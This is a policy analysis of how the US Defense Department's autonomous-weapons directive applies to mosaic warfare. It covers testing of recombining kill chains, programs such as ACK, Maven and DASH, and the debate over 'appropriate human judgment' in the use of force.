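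The department could have conducted reviews in secret, so the lack of announcements does not prove there were none. As of July 2026, Just Security had found no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also no direct Pentagon statement that it had not. It cited Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as a project that could eventually cross the threshold. These jet skis would suit a mosaic force, and if they selected their own targets for attack, they would resemble the second case in the table.

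Congress has responded by requiring the Pentagon to report annually to the congressional defense committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The first report was due by December 31, 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, part of that year's defense policy act, requires the first report to cover all periods that the Secretary of Defense considers relevant, so it could explain what happened before 2019 as well as after if the Secretary chose to include those years. The reports may have classified annexes, so the public could learn much less than the committees do.

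The following year's act added legal reviews to the reports and created a separate requirement to report waivers. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the Secretary must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The annual reports run only through 2029, but the waiver requirement has no end date and also applies to "any successor directive", so replacing Directive 3000.09 would not by itself end the duty to report waivers.

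The Senate committee's draft bill for fiscal year 2027 would also set up a repository for data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. It would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. But the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could make it harder to produce the evidence senior officials need before fielding.

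The congressional committees also receive no waiver notice when an office decides that its weapon is exempt from senior review, because an exempt weapon needs no waiver. In mosaic warfare, an office might decide that an armed escort was only "defending" a boat, or that an automatic launcher and its targeting software were separate systems. The office should record its reasons for any exemption, but Section 1061 does not require it to send those records to Congress.

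## Can a review done in advance cover a force that recombines during battle?

A review in advance can cover the weapons in a mosaic force and the limits on how software may combine them, but not every kill chain the software might build. Senior officials approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, often years before anyone fires it in combat. At 2:45 a.m. in the strait, the force may be using a kill chain that the software formed only four minutes earlier by linking two armed drones to a camera drone.

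The mismatch between advance review and a force that recombines during battle is smaller if each armed unit counts as a separate weapon system. Officials approve a type of missile, not each launch, and no one expects a new review when a crew switches radios. If the whole kill chain counts as the weapon system, officials would have to review a combination that does not exist yet. Even if the missile is reviewed separately, testers need some idea of which sensors and software will supply its targets, because bad data can send a working missile to the wrong ship.

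Clark and colleagues describe a similar problem in buying the force. They write that its requirements will be "difficult to establish well in advance of a system's deployment", because the mix of units will depend on which are available, the threat and the commander's tasks. They would instead judge a new system by how much it improves a range of likely force packages in simulations or experiments. The Hudson Institute study proposes that commanders compose forces "close to the time of use". It also proposes tailoring radio signals, decision aids and electronic warfare algorithms to new threats, so the units themselves could change as well as their combinations.

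### Four hundred kill chains from 23 units

Suppose a force has 10 sensors, 5 relays and 8 weapons, and a kill chain needs one of each. There are 10 × 5 × 8 = 400 possible chains. If every unit can run either of two software versions, each chain has eight variants, for a total of 3,200. Two chains may also operate at once. After the first takes its three units, 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 chains remain for the second, so even with one software version there are 400 × 252 ÷ 2 = 50,400 possible pairs.

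Testing every chain separately would be impractical. To have 95 percent confidence that a chain attacks the wrong target in fewer than 1 in 100 engagements, testers need 299 independent trials without such an error. For 400 chains, that comes to 119,600 trials.

Testers can reduce this number by grouping units by model. If there are two models of sensor, one of relay and three of weapon, there are only six types of chain. Testers can also use a method from software testing and try every pair of units instead of every chain. Eighty well-chosen chains are enough to test each sensor with every relay and weapon, and each relay with every weapon. This should reveal a drone that sends coordinates in a format one of the launchers misreads. It could miss a fault that appears only when three particular units work together, since 320 chains remain untried.

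Clark and colleagues measure how hard a force is for an enemy to understand by counting its possible kill chains. Their chart of the third wargame plots this number on a scale that runs to 100,000. The same variety makes the force harder to test, and the wargames did not make testing easier. They relied on the assumption that units could exchange data, through translation software such as STITCHES if necessary, and on a deterministic model, which always gives the same result for the same inputs. The games are evidence about how quickly people could plan and how many actions they could take, but not about how often a kill chain would attack a ferry.

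### Faults that appear only in combination

The directive requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Emergent behavior comes from how parts interact, so testing each part alone may not reveal it.

Suppose the major forbids an attack on any ship until two drones have identified it. The first drone mistakes a ferry for a landing ship and shares that label. The second has a poor view, and its software uses the first drone's label as evidence for its own identification. Both report a landing ship, and the control system counts two identifications, although the second relied partly on the first. Each drone might have passed its own tests, and the control system has followed the major's rule.

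Clark and colleagues want systems that cause "useful emergent behavior" in force packages. They would screen new ideas through simulations or experiments before spending much on development. The same trials could expose harmful behavior, but only if someone looked for it, and Clark and colleagues propose measuring success by the force's performance.

It is also unclear who would have to test the combination. Paragraph 2.9.b of the directive makes each military service responsible for testing its own weapons, and 2.9.a(4) requires appropriate testing whether or not the weapon's mission is joint. A Navy drone and a Marine launcher would both need tests, but neither paragraph assigns responsibility for testing them together.

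### When a change requires a new review or new tests

An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, intended missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially enough to take it outside the scope of its earlier approval (1.2.c(2) and 4.1.a). The Department of Defense does not define "substantially", so the need for a new review depends largely on how broadly officials wrote the earlier approval. The new review has the same two rounds as the first, so officials could not complete it during a battle.

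If engineers retrain an armed drone to recognize patrol craft as well as landing ships, its target set changes. But if the drone starts receiving positions from a radar boat instead of a camera drone, none of the five items clearly changes. Paragraph 4.1.d(2) does require monitoring for changes in "data inputs" that could contribute to failures, but the directive does not require another review for every such change.

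The result is different if the new connection lets software select targets for a launcher whose crew used to select them. Under paragraph 1.2.c(1), an autonomous weapon made by modifying a non-autonomous one counts as a weapon that has never had a review. The modified launcher would therefore need a review unless an exemption applied.

The testing rules refer to a system's operating state, "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". After a weapon's initial operational testing, tests of its software must identify any new states. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can then order further tests of each new or revised state. Changes to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move from one state to another, may require new operational tests of the whole system.

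A launcher might be on standby, ready for the crew to fire, or ready to fire automatically. If the control system can be connected, disconnected or updating, the two together have nine states and 72 possible changes from one state to another. Some changes are dangerous even when both states are familiar. In the 2003 Patriot accident, changing launchers from standby to ready set off an automatic engagement. If the choice of units also counted as part of the system's state, the 400 chains would be 400 states, with 159,600 possible changes between them.

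If the drone and the launcher are separate weapons, a program office could fairly argue that recomposition creates no new state in either, because it changes none of their software. That argument is much weaker if the chain is the weapon, because replacing a sensor then changes the system itself.

### The combatant commander's duty

The rules on new reviews and tests mostly concern program offices. During battle, the most relevant rule is paragraph 2.12.c, which makes the combatant commander (the senior officer in charge of US operations in a region or of a particular kind) responsible for keeping exempt weapons within their exemptions unless the senior officials approve otherwise. An escort drone that is exempt because it defends a boat may not be sent to hunt landing ships just because the control system rates that as a better use.

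Paragraph 2.12.a also requires commanders to use weapons consistently with their design, testing, operator training and doctrine. A strict reading would rule out any untested combination. A looser reading would allow the armed drone to use positions from the radar boat if they were as accurate and recent as the data in the drone's tests. The looser reading is more practical, since armed forces routinely connect weapons to new radios and sensors, but someone has to know what data the tests used.

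The combatant commander may be a thousand miles from the strait and out of contact, so the restrictions have to be in place before the fighting starts. Staff could keep certain weapons out of the major's force, or engineers could make the control system reject certain combinations. The control system would then need a machine-readable record of each weapon's approved uses. Clark and colleagues do not include approvals among the data in a unit's bid.

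The duty may soon apply to a new headquarters, the US Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon plans for it to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. It needs authorization from Congress to become a combatant command. Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities," so it might develop weapons as well as use them. It could then retest a weapon quickly after a change in the field, but the commander who wanted to use the weapon would also be in charge of testing it.

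### Approving the control system once

One option is to approve the software that builds the chains. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one. Under that definition, a control system with this ability would need its own senior review. The directive's current text supports such a review if the software's output can trigger a weapon, though a program office could dispute that reading.

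The officials could approve the control system for certain weapons, areas, periods and types of target. Paragraph 4.1 requires no further review of a weapon system that a previous approval covers, so chains within those limits could form without another review. Testers could run the software through thousands of simulated situations and look for any order that broke a limit, which is much easier than trying every chain in the field.

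The chains themselves would remain largely untested. In the case of the mistaken ferry, the mistake happened even though the control system obeyed its limits. A sensor that joined the force after the tests could also supply a kind of data the software had never processed. If engineers substantially changed the planning algorithms, the control system might need another review, which would discourage the frequent updates that the Hudson Institute study recommends.

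CSIS wants evaluators to analyze missions afterward and assess the risks as the military gradually gives software more autonomy. It also recommends starting experiments now in training and exercises, which the directive allows without a fielding review. Mistakes there would be far less serious than mistakes in the strait, although an exercise can reproduce only some of what an enemy might do.

### Approving each armed unit and barring the network from selecting targets

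The second option fits the existing text most easily. Each launcher and armed drone would keep its own category, and officials would review those that needed it. A drone approved to search for ships could still select them with its own software. The network could pass on pictures and positions, but a launcher would accept a target only after an operator had selected it.

This would also simplify testing. The services could set a common standard for the accuracy, age and format of target data, then test each of the 23 units against it, which would require 23 sets of tests instead of 400.

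Those tests would not show what happens when several small errors add up, such as when a slightly outdated target position reaches a fast missile through a slow relay. They also would not show how two approved weapons might interfere with each other, for example by attacking the same ship while another gets through. The person selecting the target could still rely on a false identification from the network.

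The directive exempts the supervised, networked defense of a distant base from senior review, but the ban could prohibit it, so the ban would need an exception for defense. The ban would also stop one drone from giving another a new target during an outage.

### Approving a limited set of combinations

Officials could instead approve certain types of chain, such as one model of camera drone with one model of relay and either of two launchers. The directive does not prevent them from treating these combinations as versions of one weapon system. Testers could check how each type performs with jamming, delays and missing units. The control system would then be allowed to use only those types for automatic attacks.

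Even if the 23 units were limited to six approved types of chain, the software could still form 400 individual chains, and the enemy would still have trouble telling which drone was guiding which missile. But the force would lose improvised combinations, such as one with an allied launcher that no one had expected to use.

Interactions between several approved chains operating at once would remain mostly untested, as would any software version released after the trials. A unit's condition could also matter, since a damaged camera may behave very differently from the one tested.

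This option fits both texts best of the three, especially with a rule for combinations outside the approved set. The control system could still propose these combinations, but an operator would have to select the target. At 2:45 a.m., the major could look at the camera drone's pictures and choose the three remaining landing ships as targets for the armed drones. If the major were out of contact, a launcher crew could still choose a target, but drones in an unapproved combination would have to continue with targets a person had already selected or stop attacking.

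### Who would do the testing?

All three options depend on people who can design realistic tests and recognize a bad result. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an independent Pentagon office, judges how well new weapons perform. The services run most of the tests, but under the directive DOT&E sets testing standards, approves test plans for major programs and others it oversees, and directs much of the testing after a weapon changes.

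Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office in May 2025. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he described some of the office's functions as redundant and not required by law, and argued that they slowed the delivery of weapons. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the office had 94 people before the order and would keep 46. The Office of Senator Warren (2026), citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports a cut in authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. The number of programs the office oversaw also fell, from 265 to 173. On those figures, the office had about two programs for each authorized civilian post before the cuts and almost six afterward.

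GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that some staff became responsible for programs in areas of warfare they did not know well. This is a particular problem for mosaic warfare because one chain may include a boat, a radio network and a missile.

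The office's acting head gave a more positive account in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that it had continued to ensure adequate testing. But that fiscal year ended only four months after the cuts, while GAO conducted its audit from January to June 2026, so GAO had longer to see their effects. GAO's findings concern weapons in general, not autonomous weapons specifically. They show weaker independent oversight but do not show that any particular test was skipped.

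Many mosaic units might get less attention than larger weapons anyway. Clark and colleagues recommend buying them through middle-tier acquisition, a faster process for prototypes and rapid fielding. The directive's testing rules apply to these programs whether or not DOT&E oversees them. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of such programs, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), but GAO still found that the drive for speed could outpace the office. The update to the directive could make it even harder for the office to keep up if it compressed testing, a possibility Gallego (2026) raised in his letter to Hegseth.

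Simulation could make up for some of the shortage. In a separate report on test policy, GAO recommended repeated testing throughout development, including with digital twins, which are virtual copies of real equipment. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of that report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. With digital twins of all 23 units, testers could simulate the 400 chains and save field trials for those that failed or came close to failing. They would still need the field trials because the directive requires realistic operational testing. A digital twin also reproduces only the behavior its designers included. If the designers had never measured how the camera drone performs under a new kind of jamming, all 400 simulated chains could contain the same mistake.

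## Where do current US programs place the human decision?

In most of the US programs that officials have described publicly, software makes a suggestion, a person accepts or rejects it, and a weapon or its crew gets an order only after the person accepts. The programs differ in what the person chooses and in how much the software does afterward.

A four-step scale makes the programs easier to compare. In the strait, software *informs* if it marks a landing ship on the major's map, and *recommends* if it proposes that a particular launcher attack the ship. It *assigns after approval* if it sends the orders after the major accepts the proposal. It *selects and engages* if it picks the ship and starts the attack with no further human action.

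The last step on this scale corresponds to what the directive calls an autonomous weapon system, though the directive does not use the scale itself. Software at any of the first three steps can support a semi-autonomous weapon, as long as an operator selects the targets.

### DARPA's tools for connecting and choosing units

STITCHES is software that translates data between military systems with different formats, some of them more than 40 years old. Jimmy Jones, who managed the DARPA program behind it, describes a database that links each kind of message to others with the same meaning. The software follows those links from the sender's format to the receiver's and generates a converter. He says this connects systems in minutes to hours instead of months to years. The systems keep their existing hardware and software and need not adopt a common standard.

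Lockheed Martin and DARPA used STITCHES in a flight test to pass data between a ground station, a C-12 aircraft and other test aircraft, according to C4ISRNET's *Is the Google Translate of sensor systems coming?* (2018). Defense Daily reported that STITCHES became an Air Force program and a fielded system in July 2021. During an exercise that month, it helped combine satellite images and the output of Project Maven's software into a shared picture of the battlefield. Carkhuff's Air Force article *350th Spectrum Warfare Wing and Partners Demonstrate New EMS Capabilities* describes a later test at an air base in Arizona that linked existing systems to create a new electronic warfare capability. After that test, Jones called STITCHES "an effect chain creator."

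People decide which systems STITCHES connects. By itself, STITCHES only informs, because it does not propose targets or weapons. But a connection that puts a ship's position on the major's map could also send that position to a launcher, so where STITCHES falls on the scale depends on the software at each end.

DARPA's program page for Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK) describes a decision aid that helps commanders choose sensors, weapons and supporting units from any of the services. It adapts e-commerce methods, treating units that need help as customers and units that can provide it as suppliers. Units signal when they are available, the head of the DARPA office explains in C4ISRNET's *A weapon system ‘raises its hand’ if available under DARPA program*, and the user picks from the list ACK proposes. This closely resembles the bidding that Clark and colleagues propose for a mosaic force.

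DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes an Air Force demonstration that used both tools from August 31 to September 4, 2020. In one scenario, an air commander had to stop incoming cruise missiles. ACK analyzed thousands of options, then recommended a set of units and a "play" for directing them. After the commander selected the play, ACK sent it to a fire-control system and another command program. Automated messages then scrambled fighters to intercept the missiles, and STITCHES handled the communication between machines.

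ACK therefore assigned units after approval. The commander chose before the fighters took off, and the software passed on the orders. DARPA does not say how many options the commander saw, how long the choice took or whether the pilots had to decide again before firing. It is also unclear whether the play identified particular missiles, and so whether the commander selected the targets by approving it.

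DARPA, reporting on its own programs, called the demonstration a success but published no error rate. According to Shephard Media's *BAE Systems continues ACK work*, the software's developers later received a $6.5 million contract to continue the work after showing in a live exercise that the software could update plans in real time.

In ACK, a unit can offer an effect, such as stopping a ship, without revealing how it would achieve it. This protects secret capabilities, but it also means the major could approve the offer without knowing whether a crew or an armed drone would choose the ship.

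### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because drones were collecting more video than analysts could watch. Its software informs analysts by picking out objects of interest in the footage. The Maven Smart System goes further. According to ARI, its algorithm surfaces targets and humans decide what to do with them, which places the system at the second step, recommending.

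It is unclear from that description whether Maven also sends orders to units after someone approves an attack. If it does, it would be at the third step, with ACK.

Unlike the DARPA demonstration, Maven's recent use was in real operations. According to news reports cited by ARI, Claude was used in the raid in Venezuela against Nicolás Maduro and in the Iran operations, where automated targeting reportedly allowed more precision strikes than people could have prepared alone in the same time. This is evidence that software can speed up targeting while people keep the formal decision. ARI's account of the Iran operations omits how many of Maven's suggestions people rejected and how long they spent on each. Outsiders would need both figures to judge how much of the decision people really keep.

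### The Air Force's battle-management experiments

The Air Force has published more numbers about its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of experiments in Las Vegas. The service divides command and control into 52 choices, and each of the 2025 experiments tested software for one part of that process. Companies wrote the software in about two weeks. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from computer screens, then used it in simulated combat.

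The table gives the results for 2025. They all come from the Air Force, which ran the experiments.

| Experiment | The software's task | Software teams | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Work out which actions toward a ship, aircraft or other object are possible, permitted and desirable | Four companies and one Air Force team | People using the software decided seven times faster | About as many as people made |
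| DASH 2, July | Rank the weapons available for an identified target | Six companies and one Air Force team | Recommendations came 16 times faster | About as many as people made |
| DASH 3, September | Propose courses of action | Six companies and one Air Force team | Less than a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | The best tool's plans were 97 percent viable, against 48 percent for people |

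The Air Force reported the number of software teams but not the number of battle managers, so readers cannot tell how much the results depended on a few individuals.

The first experiment came closest to the directive's line between operator and weapon. Its software could suggest attacking an object, rescuing it or resupplying it, within limits such as the rules of engagement. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the battle managers worked first without the software and then with it, in similar but not identical scenarios. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice.

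DASH 2 began after someone had identified the target. The software listed weapons in order of preference, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose one. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions and three minutes per problem, so a battle manager who tried to read them all would have had about 0.6 seconds for each. People can look only at the top of the list, so the ranking largely determines which weapons they consider.

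The ranking was not always reliable. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were viable and valid, although the Air Force said a single fix would have raised this above 90 percent. Major General Robert Claude gave a more cautious account of DASH 2 in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and someone approving plans quickly could easily miss them.

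The human check may also be weakest where the software is most useful. DASH 2 included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and space systems, and one Air Force battle manager told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He valued the software because it suggested options he would not have thought of, but his lack of training would also have made it hard for him to recognize a bad suggestion. A mosaic force would create this problem constantly, since its kill chains could draw on any service.

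The DASH 3 result, which looks much better, compares the best tool with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the Air Force also deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents. The company behind the best tool had reworked all of them so its software could use them, but there may not be time to do this in a real operation.

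The simulation did not fully include weather either. Staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. So the 97 percent figure does not show that developers had solved the problem with sensors and weather that Claude described after DASH 2. The figure also measures whether plans were workable, not how often they would have led to an attack on the wrong target.

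The speed figures also need care because they measure different things. The DASH 1 figure covers the time people took to decide with the software's help, while the DASH 2 and DASH 3 figures cover only the time the software took to produce recommendations. A plan produced in under a minute may still take ten minutes to check, and the Air Force has not published how long people spent checking plans in the two later experiments.

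All three experiments belong at the second step. In each, the software recommended, a person chose, and no real weapon received an order. Ohlund said that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use and that proposing courses of action was only one of 13 steps in producing a plan a force could carry out.

The Air Force has since begun to join the steps. In May 2026 it held the first Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, which combined several companies' tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early data showed much faster decisions, although the analysis was still under way. In the latest DASH, announced in September, a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers, and researchers collected data on their workload (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

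Combining tools could change the human role even if each tool still only recommends. In the 2025 experiments, a battle manager could check the output of the one function under test. If the software that suggests a target feeds directly into the software that picks a weapon, which then feeds into the software that writes the plan, a person might see only the finished plan. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the experiments, told SIGNAL Media that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker". That would be true in both arrangements, but the person would have far fewer chances to catch a mistake when the tools are linked.

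### Drone swarms and AI agents

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy names two projects that could come closer to the control system of a mosaic force. Swarm Forge is supposed to find and test new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network is supposed to develop AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for battle management, from planning a campaign to executing a kill chain.

Those goals are too general to place either project on the scale, because a single project could build agents at three different points on it. It could build one that drafts a plan for the major (recommends), one that sends the approved plan to the launchers (assigns after approval), and one that picks the next ship when the first has sunk (selects and engages).

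A swarm's place on the scale, like a single armed drone's category, depends on whether a person has selected the ships to attack or the drones look for targets themselves. The same software could prevent collisions and divide up the work in both cases, so a demonstration of drones flying together shows little about who selects the targets.

### Who will be responsible for uncrewed weapons?

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), he wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and move decisions and money closer to frontline units. The command does not exist yet, and a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. The team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, report directly to Hegseth.

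Under their November 30 memo, the team was to send guidance to the force by December 4 and must discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by December 31. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. Vincent reports that, under the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Some responsibilities could therefore move before Congress agrees to a new combatant command.

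The announced changes concern who buys uncrewed weapons, organizes the units and trains the people. They do not specify who would approve an attack or change the directive's senior review. But they could make it unclear who is responsible for legal reviews, testing and certifying operators, which the directive assigns to the military services. If the new command develops a drone itself, the Pentagon will have to decide whether those duties move to the command or stay with a service.

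The command could also make some of the duties easier to carry out. The plan includes new robotics career fields in every service, which should produce more operators who understand what an armed drone will do after launch.

An office that Hegseth created in July 2026 has a narrower job. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that it has a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. A manager of weapons programs can influence whether a drone has a mode for finding its own targets, and so whether it needs senior review, but does not approve attacks. The directive assigns that review to other officials by title, so creating the office did not by itself transfer the responsibility. Project Agincourt aims to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, so some of the office's work may later move to the new command.

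### Is any US network already choosing its own targets?

The table places each program on the scale, with older air defense weapons for comparison.

| Program | What the software proposes | What it carries out | Who approves, and when | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STITCHES | Nothing | Translates and delivers data | People choose which systems to connect | Informs |
| Maven Smart System | Possible targets | Analyzes images and other data. Its role after approval is unclear | People, before an attack | Recommends |
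| DASH tools | Actions, weapons and plans | Nothing outside a simulation | A battle manager, after seeing the options | Recommends |
| ACK | Units and a play for directing them | Sends the chosen play to other systems | The commander, before the units move | Assigns after approval |
| Swarm Forge and Agent Network | Not clear from their stated goals | Not clear | Not clear | Cannot be placed |
| Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx in automatic modes | No proposal needed | Select and fire at incoming threats | A crew turns on the mode and can intervene | Selects and engages |

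No public evidence shows a US network assembling a kill chain for a particular task and then selecting its targets without a person. In the 2020 demonstration, which came closest, software proposed the chain and sent the orders, but a commander selected the play. Patriot and Aegis do select targets in their automatic modes, but engineers connected their sensors and launchers in advance.

Secret programs may have gone further, and DARPA's early descriptions of mosaic warfare did not always include a human decision before the attack. *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) describes a drone that spots an enemy tank and passes on the coordinates, after which a distant launcher destroys the tank. The example does not mention anyone approving the shot, but it illustrated an idea and was not a report of a test.

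ACK may be technically close to the last step. In 2020 the software could already choose a play and deliver it to a fire-control system, with the commander's selection in between. If programmers let the software accept its own first recommendation, it could use the same connections to start an attack without that selection. Whether the result would be an autonomous weapon system depends partly on whether the software counts as part of the weapon.

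## Does human command amount to appropriate human judgment over the use of force?

Human command can amount to appropriate judgment, but approving a plan is not enough. The major in the strait makes a real decision about force if he or she knows what the force will attack, with which weapons and on what evidence, and can still stop the attack. If the plan identifies no ships and lets software swap the weapons later, the major is approving an attack before its targets and final weapons have been chosen. The minimum judgment required lies somewhere between these two cases, but the directive does not specify where, and its critics doubt that it sets a minimum at all.

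### What the phrase requires, and from whom

Under paragraph 1.2.a, designers must make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the rule concerns design, a drone that sends the major a clear picture of a ship and waits for an answer could satisfy it even if the major approves without looking at it.

Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates a weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement (1.2.b). The military services must certify the training of operators but not of commanders, although they must review training to ensure that both understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do (2.9.b(8)). The lack of certification for commanders' training is a weakness for a mosaic force, in which the major may make more of the important decisions than any operator.

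The directive's mention of commanders also helps the case for mosaic warfare, because it means judgment does not have to come from the person who fires. The directive also allows autonomous weapons, so it does not require a person to approve each shot.

The directive's requirement of appropriate human judgment also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so having a person select the target is not enough to show that the judgment was appropriate. A Marine who presses a button whenever a dot appears may keep a missile classified as semi-autonomous while exercising hardly any judgment. An officer may exercise a good deal of judgment in sending an autonomous drone into a stretch of sea after checking that only enemy warships are there.

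### How the wording changed between 2012 and 2023

According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the 2012 directive was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The 2023 revision kept the directive's central sentence almost word for word. The table compares that sentence and some related provisions in the Department of Defense's 2012 and 2023 texts.

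| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Designing for appropriate judgment | Weapons "shall" allow it | Weapons "will" allow it |
| Who may intervene | A "human operator" | An "operator", defined as a person |
| A weapon that cannot finish an engagement as intended | Must end it or "seek" more input before continuing | Must end it or "obtain" more input before continuing |
| Feedback on the weapon's status | "Traceable" | "Transparent" |
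| Explaining the technology | No specific rule | Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and data sources |
| Use of AI | No separate principles | Must follow the department's five AI ethical principles |

The first two changes make little difference. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that "will" replaced "shall" only to match the department's style guide, and an operator is still a person. The change from "seek" to "obtain" has received less attention but could matter more. A drone that requests instructions from the major and receives none has sought input but not obtained it, so under the 2023 wording it clearly has to stop.

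The AI principles, which the department adopted in February 2020, require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "governable" principle is the most useful here because it calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The "responsible" principle is less helpful because it requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" without explaining what "appropriate" means.

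The revision also changed the definition of an unintended engagement, which in 2012 depended on what "human operators" intended to attack and now depends on what "commanders or operators" intended. The major's intentions therefore count explicitly, even if the major does not operate a weapon. Human Rights Watch objected that the new definition refers to force "against" unintended targets instead of force "resulting in damage" to them. It feared this would exclude harm to civilian infrastructure near a target. That fear seems overstated, since the definition still covers unacceptable collateral damage.

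### Why the Pentagon chose a flexible word

The fullest official explanation of "appropriate" is in the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. It describes the word as flexible because the right level of judgment can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the setting, and even between functions of the same weapon. Less human involvement may be more appropriate when ships and bases defend themselves against incoming missiles, because weapons such as Phalanx and Patriot react faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The paper predicts that such situations will become more common as the technology improves, so the amount of judgment the policy requires could fall without any change to its text.

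The paper also distinguishes judgment over force from control over a weapon. An operator might control every part of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" by reflexively approving its recommendations. Automation could improve judgment by giving the operator more time to understand the wider situation. The paper's example is an Air Force system that carries out the pilot's wishes by taking over an aircraft about to hit the ground, then returns control once the danger has passed.

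That example is easier than an attack because software can safely assume that a pilot does not want to crash. Whether the major wants to sink a particular vessel depends on what the vessel is, who is aboard and what is nearby, and the software may be wrong about all of these.

Officials added little in 2023. At a briefing on January 30, according to Human Rights Watch, an unnamed Pentagon official was explaining why the new text had dropped a reference to losing "control" of a weapon to unauthorized parties. The official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to focus on the continuing requirement for judgment. The deletion had limited significance because the clause was about hijacking and the new text still requires protection against outside interference.

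### The objection that "appropriate" sets no minimum

Human Rights Watch's main criticism is that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. Senior officials must consider the question for weapons that need their review. For a weapon exempt from this review, the program office could design the screen, decide how much the major needs to see, and itself determine that the resulting level of judgment is appropriate.

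Saxon (2016), in *A human touch*, predicts instead that as weapons become faster, the pressure to gain a military advantage will eventually make the standard "ineffective and irrelevant". A flexible standard is especially vulnerable because each reduction in human involvement can be defended as appropriate to a faster fight. Mosaic warfare would add to the pressure, since its main promise is to make decisions faster than the enemy.

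The best-known alternative is "meaningful human control". Some supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons coined the phrase, according to the Ethical Autonomy project (2015). Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, trace it to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that pressing a "fire" button at a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, is not control in any real sense.

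The second premise is very close to the American point about reflexive approval, so both sides agree that such approval is not enough. They disagree about whether to make that a binding minimum standard. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Other autonomous weapons would be legal only with meaningful human control. By early 2023, more than 70 countries saw a need for a new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions. The United States opposed such a treaty and in 2021 proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support.

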